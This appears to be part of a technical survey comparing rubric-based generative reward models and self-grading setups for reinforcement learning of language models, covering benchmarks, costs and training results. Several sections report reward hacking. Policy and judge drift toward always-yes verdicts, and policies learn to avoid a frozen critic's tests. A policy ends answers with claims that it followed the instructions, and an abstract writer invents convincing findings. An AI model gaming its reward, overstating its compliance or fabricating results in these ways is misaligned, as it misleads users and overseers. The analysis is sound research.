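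A comparison run helps separate these two causes. When a frozen copy of the starting policy graded the responses, IFEval accuracy was almost unchanged after 200 steps, at 73.8%. The frozen judge had the same blind spots that the trainable judge started with, and it was evidently too weak to teach the policy anything, but it did no visible harm. The damage appeared when the judge could change. However, the runs differ in length, so the frozen judge might also have failed later.

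Dash and colleagues add several safeguards:

- **Repeated grading.** The judge answers each item several times, and the share of "yes" answers replaces a single verdict.
- **Labelled examples.** The model also trains as a judge on responses with known labels for each item. These labels are the anchor.
- **Replayed responses.** The policy's own recent responses join the judge's training data if the repeated answers mostly agree. An item counts as met if at least 75% of the answers are "yes" and as failed if at most 37.5% are. Anything in between is left out.
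- **A penalty on "yes" answers.** If a response fails any item on its checklist, training discourages the "yes" answers it received.

The penalty is a blunt instrument. A response can fail one item and meet the other five, so some of the discouraged answers are correct. This may be why a smaller penalty worked better:

| Training (100 steps) | IFEval |
|---|---|
| None | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, 3 answers per item, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8% |
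| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 75.6% |
| Replayed responses added | 76.3% |
| 8 answers per item instead of 3 | 77.0% |

The safeguards turned a loss into a gain of about three points, but these runs lasted only 100 steps, a quarter as long as the run that collapsed. They do not show that the safeguards prevent collapse over a longer run. The gain is also modest compared with training against a separate frozen judge of 20 or 120 billion parameters, which brought the same policy to 84–85% after 500 steps. Self-grading avoids running a larger judge, but the policy learned much less in this experiment.

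### Setting the judge against the policy

In always-yes collapse, the policy and the judge both earn reward when the judge gives a generous verdict. Adversarial training removes this shared incentive by rewarding the judge for finding fault with the policy's responses.

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the judge with a critic, which reads a response and names one criterion it probably fails. For a biography, the criterion might be that a stated birth year is correct, and for a program it is a test case. An outside validator checks only this criterion. If the response fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed. Both models learn through DPO from pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful output.

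The method rests on a simple observation. If a response has to meet every criterion in a set $C$, its reward is

$$\min_{c \in C} R(x, y, c),$$

where $R$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $c$ and 0 otherwise. A single failure makes the minimum 0, so a critic that finds the failure makes it unnecessary to check anything else. A perfect critic would give the same reward as a complete rubric. A weak one lets faulty responses pass.

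Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies. After training with the critic, 88.9% of the model's factual claims were correct, compared with 86.7% after training in which the validator checked every claim and 72.3% after training with a frozen reward model. Training with the critic needed 76,800 checks, while checking every claim needed 438,949.

They also tested the effect of freezing the critic, with a smaller policy:

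| Critic | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Trained with the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained, but with random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

The frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct claims, but partly because the policy wrote fewer claims. In the coding experiment, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the policy learned to avoid the critic's usual tests. For a critic that kept training, the share stayed above 39%. The policy's learning depended on the anchor, and with random verdicts it learned nothing from the same game with the critic (last row of the table).

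*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) presents Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), which uses a collection of good answers as the anchor and needs no validator. The judge receives a prompt and one final answer, without the policy's reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer comes from the collection rather than from the policy. This probability is the policy's reward. The judge learns by ordinary supervised training, since the source of every answer is known.

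A judge that separates the two sources too easily gives the policy little to learn from, so training skips the judge's update when the judge's recent accuracy is above a threshold. In their largest experiment, Bou and colleagues also include older answers from the policy in the judge's training data, so that the judge can still detect earlier tricks, and compute the reward with a slowly changing average of the judge's weights.

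On three tasks with checkable answers, they compared RAL with training on the exact reward. The judges' sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Task | Exact reward | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge | Imitating the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8% | 86.1% (0.6) | 94.9% (4) | 0.5% |
| Reaching a target number with code | 85.8% | 71.8% (1.7) | 87.8% (32) | 44.9% |
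| Deriving a chemical formula | 67.9% | 77.3% (8) | 81.6% (32) | 94.5% |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched the exact reward on the first two tasks, within the margin of error, and beat it on the third. It also trained for longer. On the chemistry task, the exact reward is 0 for every wrong formula, while the judge can score a nearly correct formula higher than one that is far off. But simple imitation beat both methods there, so reinforcement learning was a poor choice for that task.

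The final experiment has no exact reward. Given only the title of a grant proposal, the policy writes an abstract, and biomedical experts try to tell it from the real one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time after the model was trained with RAL, compared with 44% before training and at most 37% for three leading commercial models. Five language-model judges chose wrongly less often, about 35% of the time. These results measure how closely the generated abstracts resemble real ones. The policy has no research results to draw on, so it invents the preliminary findings in its abstracts, and an anchor made of examples rewards it for making them convincing.

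Bou and colleagues also trained a policy to write abstracts for a frozen commercial judge, which was told that the real abstracts were biomedical. Of 128 abstracts at the end of training, 125 were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With RAL, nearly all abstracts were biomedical and their topics stayed varied. The frozen judge was also a different model and compared abstracts in pairs, so freezing is not the only possible cause of the difference.

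### What remains after training

These systems exist mainly to produce a better policy, and few of them leave behind a pointwise scorer that a developer could use elsewhere.

| System | Anchor | Do the judge's scores train the policy? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | Reference answers and a rule-based checker | Yes | A separate pointwise scorer that needs a reference answer |
| URPO | Preference labels and checked answers | On open-ended prompts | A policy that can score a list of responses |
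| V1-PairRL | Test cases | No | A policy that can compare two programs |
| Soft-SVeRL | Labelled checklist items | Yes | A policy that can grade one response against a checklist |
| RLAC | An outside validator | No, the validator's verdicts do | A critic that proposes criteria but gives no scores |
| RAL | Example answers | Yes | A separate pointwise scorer, which can be discarded |

Soft-SVeRL's judge is most similar to RUBRIC-ARROW's because it grades one response at a time, item by item. But it shares its weights with the policy, so further training of the policy also changes the judge. A developer who wants stable scores would have to save a copy and use it as an ordinary frozen judge.

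RAL's judge is separate and pointwise, but its scores depend on the current policy as well as the answer. If an answer has probability $p$ in the reference collection and $q$ under the current policy, a perfect judge trained on equal numbers of reference and policy answers would score it $p/(p+q)$. An answer with $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$ scores 0.75, but the same answer scores 0.5 once the policy writes it as often as it appears in the references. The final judge therefore becomes less useful as a general scorer as the policy improves. Once the policy matches the references completely, a perfect judge gives every answer 0.5 and can't rank them.

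A judge trained on one policy's responses can still be useful for grading another's if its labels come from a fixed standard. Chen and colleagues trained their models to grade only their own solutions, then tested them on solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3%, and the two larger models improved by five or six points.

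## Ranking accuracy and cost against separately trained reward models

A preference benchmark is a set of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label for the best one. A reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it ranks the labeled response first. Jiang and colleagues report ten such scores for RUBRIC-ARROW, and Xu and colleagues report the same ten for Rubric-ARM.

RewardBench provides two scores, one for ordinary chat pairs and one for a harder set that includes the birding and thumb-war examples. FollowBench, PPE-IFEval, InfoBench and IFBench test how well responses follow instructions. The chat part of RM-Bench has pairs that differ in small details or in style. RewardBench2 requires the scorer to find the best of four responses, and its two scores cover precise instructions (Precise IF) and staying on topic (Focus). HelpSteer3 is a collection of human preferences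 and provides one score. FollowBench and InfoBench originally graded single responses, so both teams sampled two responses from one model and used each benchmark's checker to find the violations.

### The ten-score averages

| System | Training of generator and judge | Judge | One run | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | None | Pointwise | 57.3% | – |
| RUBRIC-ARROW, warm-up only | Separate | Pointwise | 69.3% | 72.0% |
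| Rubric-RM | Separate | Pairwise | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| RIFL | Separate | Pointwise | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | Joint | Pointwise | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Rubric-ARM | Joint | Pairwise | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Jiang and colleagues call Rubric-RM the strongest rubric-based baseline and report that RUBRIC-ARROW leads it by 3.0 points. But RIFL has a higher average than Rubric-RM in the same table, and RUBRIC-ARROW leads RIFL by only 1.4 points. RIFL also beats RUBRIC-ARROW on four of the ten benchmarks, including FollowBench (81.2% to 78.2%). With five votes, RUBRIC-ARROW's lead over RIFL grows to 3.1 points because voting helps RIFL much less. The table omits Rubric-ARM, the only system discussed here with a higher average than RUBRIC-ARROW.

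Reinforcement learning improved all ten of RUBRIC-ARROW's scores. The gain is 3.8 points in single runs and 3.6 with voting, so it is more than a reduction in the judge's random errors. By contrast, most of the one-point gain from ReVeR's generator training disappeared when the judge graded each response five times. Still, RUBRIC-ARROW's warmed-up models would reach 72.0% with five votes and no reinforcement learning, about a point less than a single run of the finished scorer.

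Majority voting is a little artificial for a pointwise scorer. The system picks a winner in each run, and the majority decides. Training a policy requires a score for each response, so a developer would average five scores instead, which Jiang and colleagues did not test.

Commercial models were more accurate even in 2025. Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 78.5% on the same ten scores, so the case for a small trained scorer depends more on cost and control than on accuracy.

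### The price of scoring each response alone

Rubric-ARM beats RUBRIC-ARROW by 1.7 points in single runs and by 0.6 with voting. Both start from Qwen-3-8B and learn from the general-domain part of OpenRubrics, so the gap roughly measures the accuracy lost by giving up side-by-side comparison. The gap was about the same before training, when Qwen-3-8B averaged 58.9% as a pairwise judge with rubrics and 57.3% as a pointwise one.

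Almost all of the 1.7-point gap comes from two benchmarks. Rubric-ARM leads by 7.5 points on FollowBench and 8.6 on Focus. On the other eight, the two averages differ by less than a tenth of a point. Pairwise comparison may make it easier to notice when a response wanders off topic, which would explain the lead on Focus. But RUBRIC-ARROW does slightly better on PPE-IFEval, IFBench and Precise IF, where one might expect pairwise comparison to help in a similar way.

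Other differences between the two systems could also have widened or narrowed the gap. Rubric-ARM's judge can write up to 4,096 tokens, while RUBRIC-ARROW's is limited to 1,024. Rubric-ARM also has no bonus for short rubrics, and its judge learns from a different reward.

Pointwise scoring can lose much more accuracy when the scores are too coarse. Jiang and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1-mini to write rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to apply them. The pairwise version averaged 71.3% accuracy, and the pointwise version 42.1%. On PPE-IFEval, the pointwise version was right on 26.4% of pairs, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Ties probably account for most of these errors, since a judge that was merely bad at grading would do no worse than chance.

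### The missing comparison

RUBRIC-ARROW's 3.8-point gain from reinforcement learning combines improvements in the judge, improvements in the generator, and any further gain from training each against the current version of the other, which is the only part specific to joint training.

A fair control would start from the same warmed-up models. The judge would train for three rounds on rubrics from the original generator, and the generator would train for three rounds against the original judge. Combining the trained judge and generator would give a separately trained scorer with the same data, rewards and number of updates. Joint training would account for only 0.3 of the 3.8 points if this scorer reached 72.8%, but 3.1 if it reached 70%.

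Jiang and colleagues do not report this control, or the accuracy of a system in which only the judge or only the generator was trained with reinforcement learning. They ablate only the length bonus and the margins. In the February 2026 version of the Rubric-ARM paper, Xu and colleagues reverse the order of the phases and remove the format term, but they report no experiment in the main text or appendix that trains one part alone. There is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning helps both systems, but not that training the two parts jointly does.

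Comparisons with Rubric-RM also do not isolate the effect of joint training. Rubric-RM learned only by imitation, so reinforcement learning on the judge alone might explain Rubric-ARM's better results. Xu and colleagues tested both systems on WritingPreferenceBench, whose creative and professional writing was not part of their training. Rubric-ARM averaged 63.2% and Rubric-RM 60.3%, but the true gap may be larger because the figure for Rubric-RM is higher than seven of its eight genre scores. Changing the order of the two responses moved Rubric-ARM's accuracy by an average of 1.3 points over six benchmarks, compared with 2.5 for Rubric-RM.

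In other systems, most of the improvement seems to come from the judge. Hu and colleagues attributed 3.5 of CE-RM's 4.6 points to better grading, and reinforcement learning on ReVeR's generator alone added only one point. If RUBRIC-ARROW is similar, most of its gain came from the judge phases, though the judge may still have needed a generator that kept improving.

### ReVeR's label-blind distillation

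ReVeR is the strongest separately trained pointwise alternative among these systems. Its generator and judge are two copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each half the size of RUBRIC-ARROW's models. ReVeR uses distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger teacher model, in this case DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Liu and Wang designed the distillation to avoid a mismatch in the OpenRubrics data. Those rubrics reflect a comparison of two responses, but the generator that imitates them gets only the prompt. It can't work out from the prompt why a rubric mentions a flaw that happened to occur in one of the responses. Liu and Wang therefore gave the teacher exactly the information that the student would have:

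$$(z, R) \sim T(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \tau^+ \sim T(\cdot \mid x, y^+, R), \qquad \tau^- \sim T(\cdot \mid x, y^-, R).$$

The teacher $T$ generates reasoning $z$ and a rubric $R$ from the prompt $x$. It then grades the preferred response $y^+$ and the other response $y^-$ in separate sessions, producing the judging records $\tau^+$ and $\tau^-$. Liu and Wang look at the label only after both responses are graded. They keep the example if the preferred response scored higher and otherwise discard it without a retry.

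Filtering kept 30,310 of 41,388 preference pairs. The teacher preferred the wrong response in 74.2% of the rejected pairs, rated the two responses equal in 19.5%, and produced invalid output in 6.3%. Each retained pair has one rubric and two judging records.

The label is never in the teacher's prompt, but it still affects the data through this selection. Suppose the teacher includes a rule about tone in half of its rubrics for one kind of request, and ranks the pair correctly 80% of the time with the rule and 60% of the time without it. After filtering, 57% of the remaining rubrics contain the rule. The student therefore learns a mild preference for criteria that separate responses, much weaker than if the teacher's prompt had included the label.

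### A judge that runs code

Language models are poor at counting by reading. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a user asked for exactly two paragraphs about a cloud storage program that included the keyword "open-source". Rubric-RM's judge counted three paragraphs in a response that had two, and chose the other response, which lacked the keyword. Rubric-ARM's judge got both points right, but it also counted by reading, and it failed on the letter p in the earlier college example.

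ReVeR's judge can write short Python programs to check what Liu and Wang call mechanical criteria, which a program can decide from the text of the response. Examples are word limits, forbidden terms, capital letters and arithmetic. The judge decides which criteria need a program, runs the program, reads the output and gives its verdicts. It relies on its own reasoning for other criteria, such as relevance. It can run up to three programs per response, each for at most three seconds. If it still lacks evidence that a response meets a hard rule, it must mark the rule as failed.

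The teacher ran a program in 58.9% of its judging sessions. About 29% of those programs crashed or timed out, and the teacher had only one attempt. The student gets three attempts so that it can repair a failed program.

Imitating these records raised the average over ReVeR's eleven benchmark scores from 57.0% to 68.1%. The teacher itself reached 71.7%.

### Joint and separate training on seven shared scores

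Liu and Wang do not include RUBRIC-ARROW in their accuracy table, but seven of the table's eleven columns also appear in Jiang and colleagues' paper. Four cover chat (two from RewardBench, plus RM-Bench and Focus), and three cover instruction following (PPE-IFEval, IFBench and Precise IF). The averages below come from the published single-run scores.

| System and stage | Chat | Instructions | All seven |
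|---|---|---|---|
| RUBRIC-ARROW's base model, untrained | 65.0% | 43.3% | 55.7% |
| RUBRIC-ARROW, warm-up only | 74.1% | 58.4% | 67.4% |
| RUBRIC-ARROW, after joint reinforcement learning | 79.2% | 61.2% | 71.5% |
| ReVeR's base model, untrained | 65.3% | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| ReVeR, imitation only | 74.6% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| ReVeR, after reinforcement learning on the generator | 73.7% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
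| Rubric-RM | 77.6% | 55.6% | 68.1% |
| Rubric-ARM | 81.9% | 59.5% | 72.3% |

Averaged over all seven scores, RUBRIC-ARROW trails ReVeR's two versions by small margins of 0.6 and 1.2 points. IFBench has 444 pairs, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the other six sets were of similar size, the standard error of the difference between two seven-score averages would be up to 1.2 points, not counting variation between training runs.

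The overall average also depends on the mix of benchmarks. RUBRIC-ARROW does better than both versions of ReVeR on every chat score and worse on every instruction score. It would have the higher average if chat made up more than about 65% of the total instead of four sevenths (57%).

ReVeR led on instruction following before any training. With ReVeR's prompts and Python interpreter, untrained Qwen3.5-4B was ten points ahead of untrained Qwen-3-8B, and the final gap is eight to ten points. On PPE-IFEval alone, untrained Qwen3.5-4B scored 70.7% and untrained Qwen-3-8B scored 52.6%. The newer base model and the interpreter therefore explain the lead better than separate training does.

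TIR-Judge, a judge trained with reinforcement learning to run code, has the same strengths and weaknesses as ReVeR, which supports the explanation based on tools. Its eight-billion-parameter version scored 83.0% on PPE-IFEval, ten points above RUBRIC-ARROW, but only 78.3% on ordinary RewardBench chat pairs, compared with RUBRIC-ARROW's 89.1%.

The chat results are more informative because the two systems started level and were still level after imitation learning. Joint reinforcement learning then raised RUBRIC-ARROW's score by 5.1 points, while reinforcement learning on the generator alone lowered ReVeR's by 0.9. This comparison is the closest substitute for the missing control, and it favours training the judge as well as the generator. However, ReVeR's reinforcement learning used only 7,118 pairs, from a different dataset and with a different reward. The comparison also cannot distinguish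 the effect of joint training from that of reinforcement learning on each part separately.

The teachers also differ. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 77.0% on the four chat scores under ReVeR's protocol, below RUBRIC-ARROW's 79.2%. A student that only imitates this teacher would have had difficulty reaching RUBRIC-ARROW's level in a single run. Reinforcement learning has an advantage here, whether or not the generator and judge are trained jointly, because preference labels from outside the teacher can correct some of the teacher's mistakes.

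Repeated grading helps ReVeR more than it helps RUBRIC-ARROW. With five gradings per response, ReVeR's two versions average 76.4% and 77.3% on the seven scores, while RUBRIC-ARROW reaches 74.3% with five votes. Liu and Wang average each response's grades before comparing responses, which also breaks ties, so part of the difference may come from how each team combines its runs.

### CDRRM and scalar reward models

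Separate training can work with very little data if the generator sees both responses. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a generator and a pairwise judge on 3,000 examples each, without reinforcement learning. A 235-billion-parameter teacher model first analysed each response on the dimensions that mattered for the prompt, quoting passages to support every observation. It then wrote a short rubric from the differences between the two analyses. The researchers kept the rubric only if a model using it chose the preferred response.

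The table compares this system with simpler versions and with two older scalar reward models, which give a number without writing any text.

| System | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Generator trained on rubrics written without the analyses | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| CDRRM's generator, untrained judge | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
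| CDRRM, both parts trained | 92.0% | 85.8% | 83.2% | 87.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% | 70.1% | 77.0% | 79.9% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 70.9% | 78.3% | 81.4% |

Here the rubrics accounted for most of the gain, and training the judge added only 1.2 points. With an untrained judge, increasing the generator's training data from 1,000 to 12,000 examples raised average accuracy only from 85.6% to 86.0%. The judge stopped improving at about 3,000 examples.

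None of these scores is directly comparable with RUBRIC-ARROW's, because Liu, Yang and colleagues use the full RewardBench and RM-Bench, including subjects other than chat. The systems also do different jobs. CDRRM's generator sees the responses before it writes its rubric, so it can write a rule against a specific flaw in one of them. In one example, the worse response broke off mid-sentence, and the first hard rule was that the answer must not do so. A pointwise scorer has to write its rubric before it sees any response, and few people would think to include that rule.

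The two scalar models did very well on RewardBench, where the 70-billion-parameter one had the highest score in the table. But on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more appealing style, their accuracies were only 46.6% and 44.8%, compared with 81.0% for the fully trained CDRRM.

These scalar models are older than the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which was trained on preference data that people and AI models curated together. Jiang and colleagues use the eight-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as a reward in their policy experiments but leave it out of their accuracy table. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Liu and Wang include it in theirs. The published comparisons so far do not show that RUBRIC-ARROW ranks responses better than an up-to-date scalar model, which would take much less compute to run.

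### The cost of a score

A scalar model reads the prompt and the response once and returns a number. RUBRIC-ARROW writes a rubric of up to 512 tokens for each prompt and a judgment of up to 1,024 tokens for each response. Jiang and colleagues compare the time that various generative systems take for 100 samples, and the averages from the ten benchmarks put these times in context:

| System | Seconds per 100 samples | Average accuracy |
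|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-7B | 25.7 | 53.8% |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 28.4 | 73.1% |
| Rubric-ARM | 33.5 | 74.8% |
| Rubric-RM | 105.1 | 70.1% |
| RM-R1-7B, DeepSeek version | 170.8 | 59.4% |
| RRM-7B | 203.4 | 57.8% |
| RM-R1-7B, Qwen version | 260.4 | 61.7% |
| RM-R1-14B, Qwen version | 322.8 | 69.9% |
| RM-R1-14B, DeepSeek version | 382.0 | 71.7% |

(The time for Rubric-ARM comes from Xu and colleagues.)

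The slowest five are reasoning reward models, which generate long reasoning before choosing the better response. RUBRIC-ARROW is more accurate than all five and 6 to 13 times as fast. Larger versions with 32 billion parameters reach 73–74% accuracy, but Jiang and colleagues report no times for them.

RUBRIC-ARROW's small speed advantage over Rubric-ARM is less certain. Jiang and colleagues timed only their own system and took the other times from earlier papers, without saying whether the hardware was the same. They also do not say whether a sample is one response or a pair. If it is one response, RUBRIC-ARROW would need a second judgment to rank a pair, so Rubric-ARM might rank pairs faster.

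Joint training does not by itself make a scorer fast. Rubric-RM is slower than Rubric-ARM even though its two models are the same size, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its longer rubrics. In the cloud-storage example, Rubric-RM wrote twelve criteria and Rubric-ARM wrote eight. A separately trained generator could also learn to write shorter rubrics.

The pointwise design needs fewer judgments when used as a training reward. For 8 rollouts of one prompt, RUBRIC-ARROW's judge runs 8 times, while Rubric-ARM's runs 16 times because it judges each rollout in both orders.

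At two bytes per weight, ReVeR's two models need about 16 gigabytes of memory, half as much as RUBRIC-ARROW's, but they generate more text. The teacher's judging records have a median length of 3,100 tokens. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so if the student generates as much text as its teacher, judging a response takes about 50% more computation than RUBRIC-ARROW's longest permitted judgment, plus the time to run programs.

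### The cost of training

RUBRIC-ARROW's reinforcement learning needs no new teacher labels, but its warm-up needs many. According to Liu and Wang, the warm-up dataset has about 119,000 graded responses, nearly twice ReVeR's 61,000 judging records. GPT-5-mini graded the responses, and the rubrics had already required two other commercial models. CDRRM's judge needed only 3,000 examples. On the published evidence, joint training has not reduced the number of teacher labels.

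It also takes longer to organise, because three rounds with two phases each require six reinforcement learning runs, one after another. ReVeR's generator and judge can learn by imitation at the same time, since both use stored teacher outputs. The version of ReVeR with a retrained generator needs one more run.

RUBRIC-ARROW's generator phase requires 12 judgments for each preference pair, and its judge phase requires another 6 or 12, depending on how one interprets the published setting of six generations. ReVeR's generator training requires 10 judgments per pair, or about 71,000 for the whole run. RUBRIC-ARROW also needs the judge in memory while the generator trains, but it doesn't need the generator in memory while the judge trains, because the generator writes all the rubrics beforehand.

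For a developer who mainly needs to check explicit instructions, the extra work is hard to justify on these results, because ReVeR after imitation alone leads by nearly eight points on that task. For general chat, RUBRIC-ARROW leads that version of ReVeR by 4.6 points, which could justify six more runs, especially if the developer has fresh preference pairs from the intended users and no budget for more teacher labels.

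### Work since May 2026

RUBRIC-ARROW still appears to be the only published scorer that trains a separate generator and a pointwise judge against each other. Two similar systems from October 2026 divide the work differently.

*EnGRICH* (2026) describes a generative reward model that learns from human-written critiques. A rubric generator lists the points a good critique should cover, and a verifier checks the reward model's critiques, rather than the responses being judged, against that list. After initial supervised training, the reward model and rubric generator continue to train while the verifier stays frozen.

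In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), one copy of Qwen3-8B both answers prompts and writes rubrics, and training alternates between the two roles. A frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters does all the grading. This limits the compute needed for training, but the judge cannot get better at applying the new criteria.

A third approach avoids training. *Rubrics on Trial* (July 2026) cites the expense of training a generator as a drawback of both Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW. It instead uses fixed language models to propose and compare improvements to each prompt's rubric. This moves the computation from training to use, so it suits a developer with a few hundred prompts better than one who needs rubrics for every prompt in a long training run.

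## Using the trained scorer as a reward

After training, Jiang and colleagues freeze RUBRIC-ARROW's generator and judge and use their scores as the reward for training a separate policy. This is a harder test than a preference benchmark, because the policy's responses change as it learns and training reinforces any responses the scorer overrates.

### Selection, pairs and direct rewards

The scores can be used to pick the best of $N$ responses, or the best and worst as a pair for DPO. GRPO uses each score directly as the reward.

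Liu and Wang filter the DPO pairs they build with ReVeR. They sample eight responses per prompt, score each twice, and average the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. They drop the prompt if its best and worst responses score within 0.05 of each other, which removes pairs whose scores may differ only by noise.

A pairwise judge can also label DPO pairs. Xu and colleagues have the policy write two responses and keep the pair only if Rubric-ARM prefers the same response whichever is shown first. For GRPO, Rubric-ARM compares each rollout with a reference response. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each rollout with all the others in its group and uses its share of wins as the reward. With eight rollouts, this reward can take eight values, compared with three for Rubric-ARM's. But the number of comparisons grows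 with the square of the group size, and training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge.

### GRPO and DPO with RUBRIC-ARROW

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO against each of five reward models. They tested the policies on IFEval, where a program checks the answers, and on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges them. AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled score, which corrects for that model's preference for long answers. The average gives half the weight to IFEval and half to the two AlpacaEval scores.

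| Reward model | IFEval | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 56.1 |
| RIFL | 78.6 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 61.9 |
| Skywork | 77.9 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 63.0 |
| RM-R1 | 78.4 | 53.2 | 42.7 | 63.2 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW, warm-up only | 79.0 | 51.4 | 44.9 | 63.6 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 80.7 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 65.4 |

Using RUBRIC-ARROW as the reward raised the average by 9.3 points. The warmed-up version, before the scorer's own reinforcement learning, raised it by 7.5, so that training added only 1.8. Using Skywork, a scalar model that needs much less compute, raised the average by 6.9 points.

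RUBRIC-ARROW's clearest advantage is on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The policy trained with RM-R1 has the highest score without length control, but its score drops by more than ten points with it, while the score of the policy trained with RUBRIC-ARROW drops by less than two points. RUBRIC-ARROW therefore seems to have rewarded long answers less than RM-R1 did.

The table below gives the DPO results for the same starting policy. Where there are two numbers, the second is for iterative DPO, which repeats the process with new responses from the improved policy.

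| Reward model | IFEval | Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 47.9 | – |
| RIFL | 79.4 / 79.7 | 47.5 / 49.7 | 52.6 / 54.0 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 / 79.4 | 48.6 / 51.3 | 53.6 / 54.0 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW, warm-up only | 78.0 / 79.4 | 47.4 / 49.4 | 51.8 / 53.2 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 80.7 / 80.3 | 50.7 / 53.0 | 53.6 / 55.2 |
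| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 / 80.8 | 51.7 / 53.4 | 53.7 / 55.7 |

The figures for Rubric-ARM come from Xu and colleagues, because Jiang and colleagues leave it out of these comparisons too. With iterative DPO, Rubric-ARM leads on all three measures by at most half a point. RUBRIC-ARROW leads on IFBench (36.7 to 35.4) and on a creative-writing benchmark (40.5 to 39.3). For DPO, then, scoring each response alone makes the results little or no worse.

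A more accurate scorer doesn't always produce a better policy. RIFL ranked 71.7% of benchmark pairs correctly and the warmed-up RUBRIC-ARROW ranked 69.3%, but GRPO produced a better policy when the warmed-up RUBRIC-ARROW was the reward.

### Choosing the best of N

Jiang and colleagues tested best-of-$N$ selection on 100 prompts from WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. A leading language model graded every candidate response using the benchmark's rubric, and the highest-graded of the first $N$ candidates set the upper bound. Rubric-RM and Skywork began to select worse responses after $N = 8$. RUBRIC-ARROW's selections stayed close to the upper bound.

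Random errors alone would not normally cause such a decline. If quality and scoring errors both follow a normal distribution, a higher score still means higher expected quality, so extra candidates help. A decline suggests that the scorer greatly overrates some rare kind of response. If 2% of a policy's responses are poor but contain something that earns the top score, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 15% with 8 candidates and 73% with 64.

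The test is small, and its upper bound depends on one language model's judgment. Liu and Wang used a firmer standard for ReVeR, the checkers that come with two instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval and MulDimIF. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The responses ReVeR chose scored 85.1 on IFEval and 60.3 on MulDimIF, 9.8 and 11.1 points better than a single response. Selecting with the checkers themselves would have gained 14.6 and 20.3 points, so ReVeR achieved 67% and 55% of the possible gain. The best of the other reward models, which did not include RUBRIC-ARROW, achieved 41% and 30%, and ReVeR did better with 4 candidates than any of them did with 16.

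### A policy that vouches for itself

Liu and Wang also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO against four rubric-based rewards. In the table, strict IFEval is the share of responses that follow every instruction in the prompt exactly as written. Arena-Hard's style-controlled score corrects for features such as length and formatting.

| Reward model | Strict IFEval | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
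|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.1 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.1 |
| Rubric-RM | 75.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 63.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 55.6 |
| ReVeR, imitation only | 76.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| ReVeR, after reinforcement learning | 76.0 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 54.6 |

With the jointly trained Rubric-ARM as the reward, the policy gained 9.1 points on Arena-Hard, but only 2.5 after correcting for style. It also became much worse at following instructions. Of its 541 IFEval responses, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those included an explicit claim to have followed the instructions. Before this training, the counts were 10 and 1.

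These additions can break the user's requirements. If a user wants an answer entirely in lowercase, a closing sentence with a capital letter makes it fail. On MulDimIF, the policy failed 63% of the requirements about capitalisation, compared with 4% for the starting policy. IFEval also has a loose version, which accepts a response if it passes without its first line, its last line or its bold and italic markings. The policy scored 75.4 on this version, slightly above the starting policy's 74.5. Many of its answers therefore failed only because of the text around them.

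*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and verbosity as known exploits in this kind of training. Rubric-ARM's use of a reference response may help self-praise spread. If the judge favors responses that claim compliance, a rollout that makes this claim beats a reference that doesn't. Once the policy's reference responses also make the claim, rollouts without it tend to lose.

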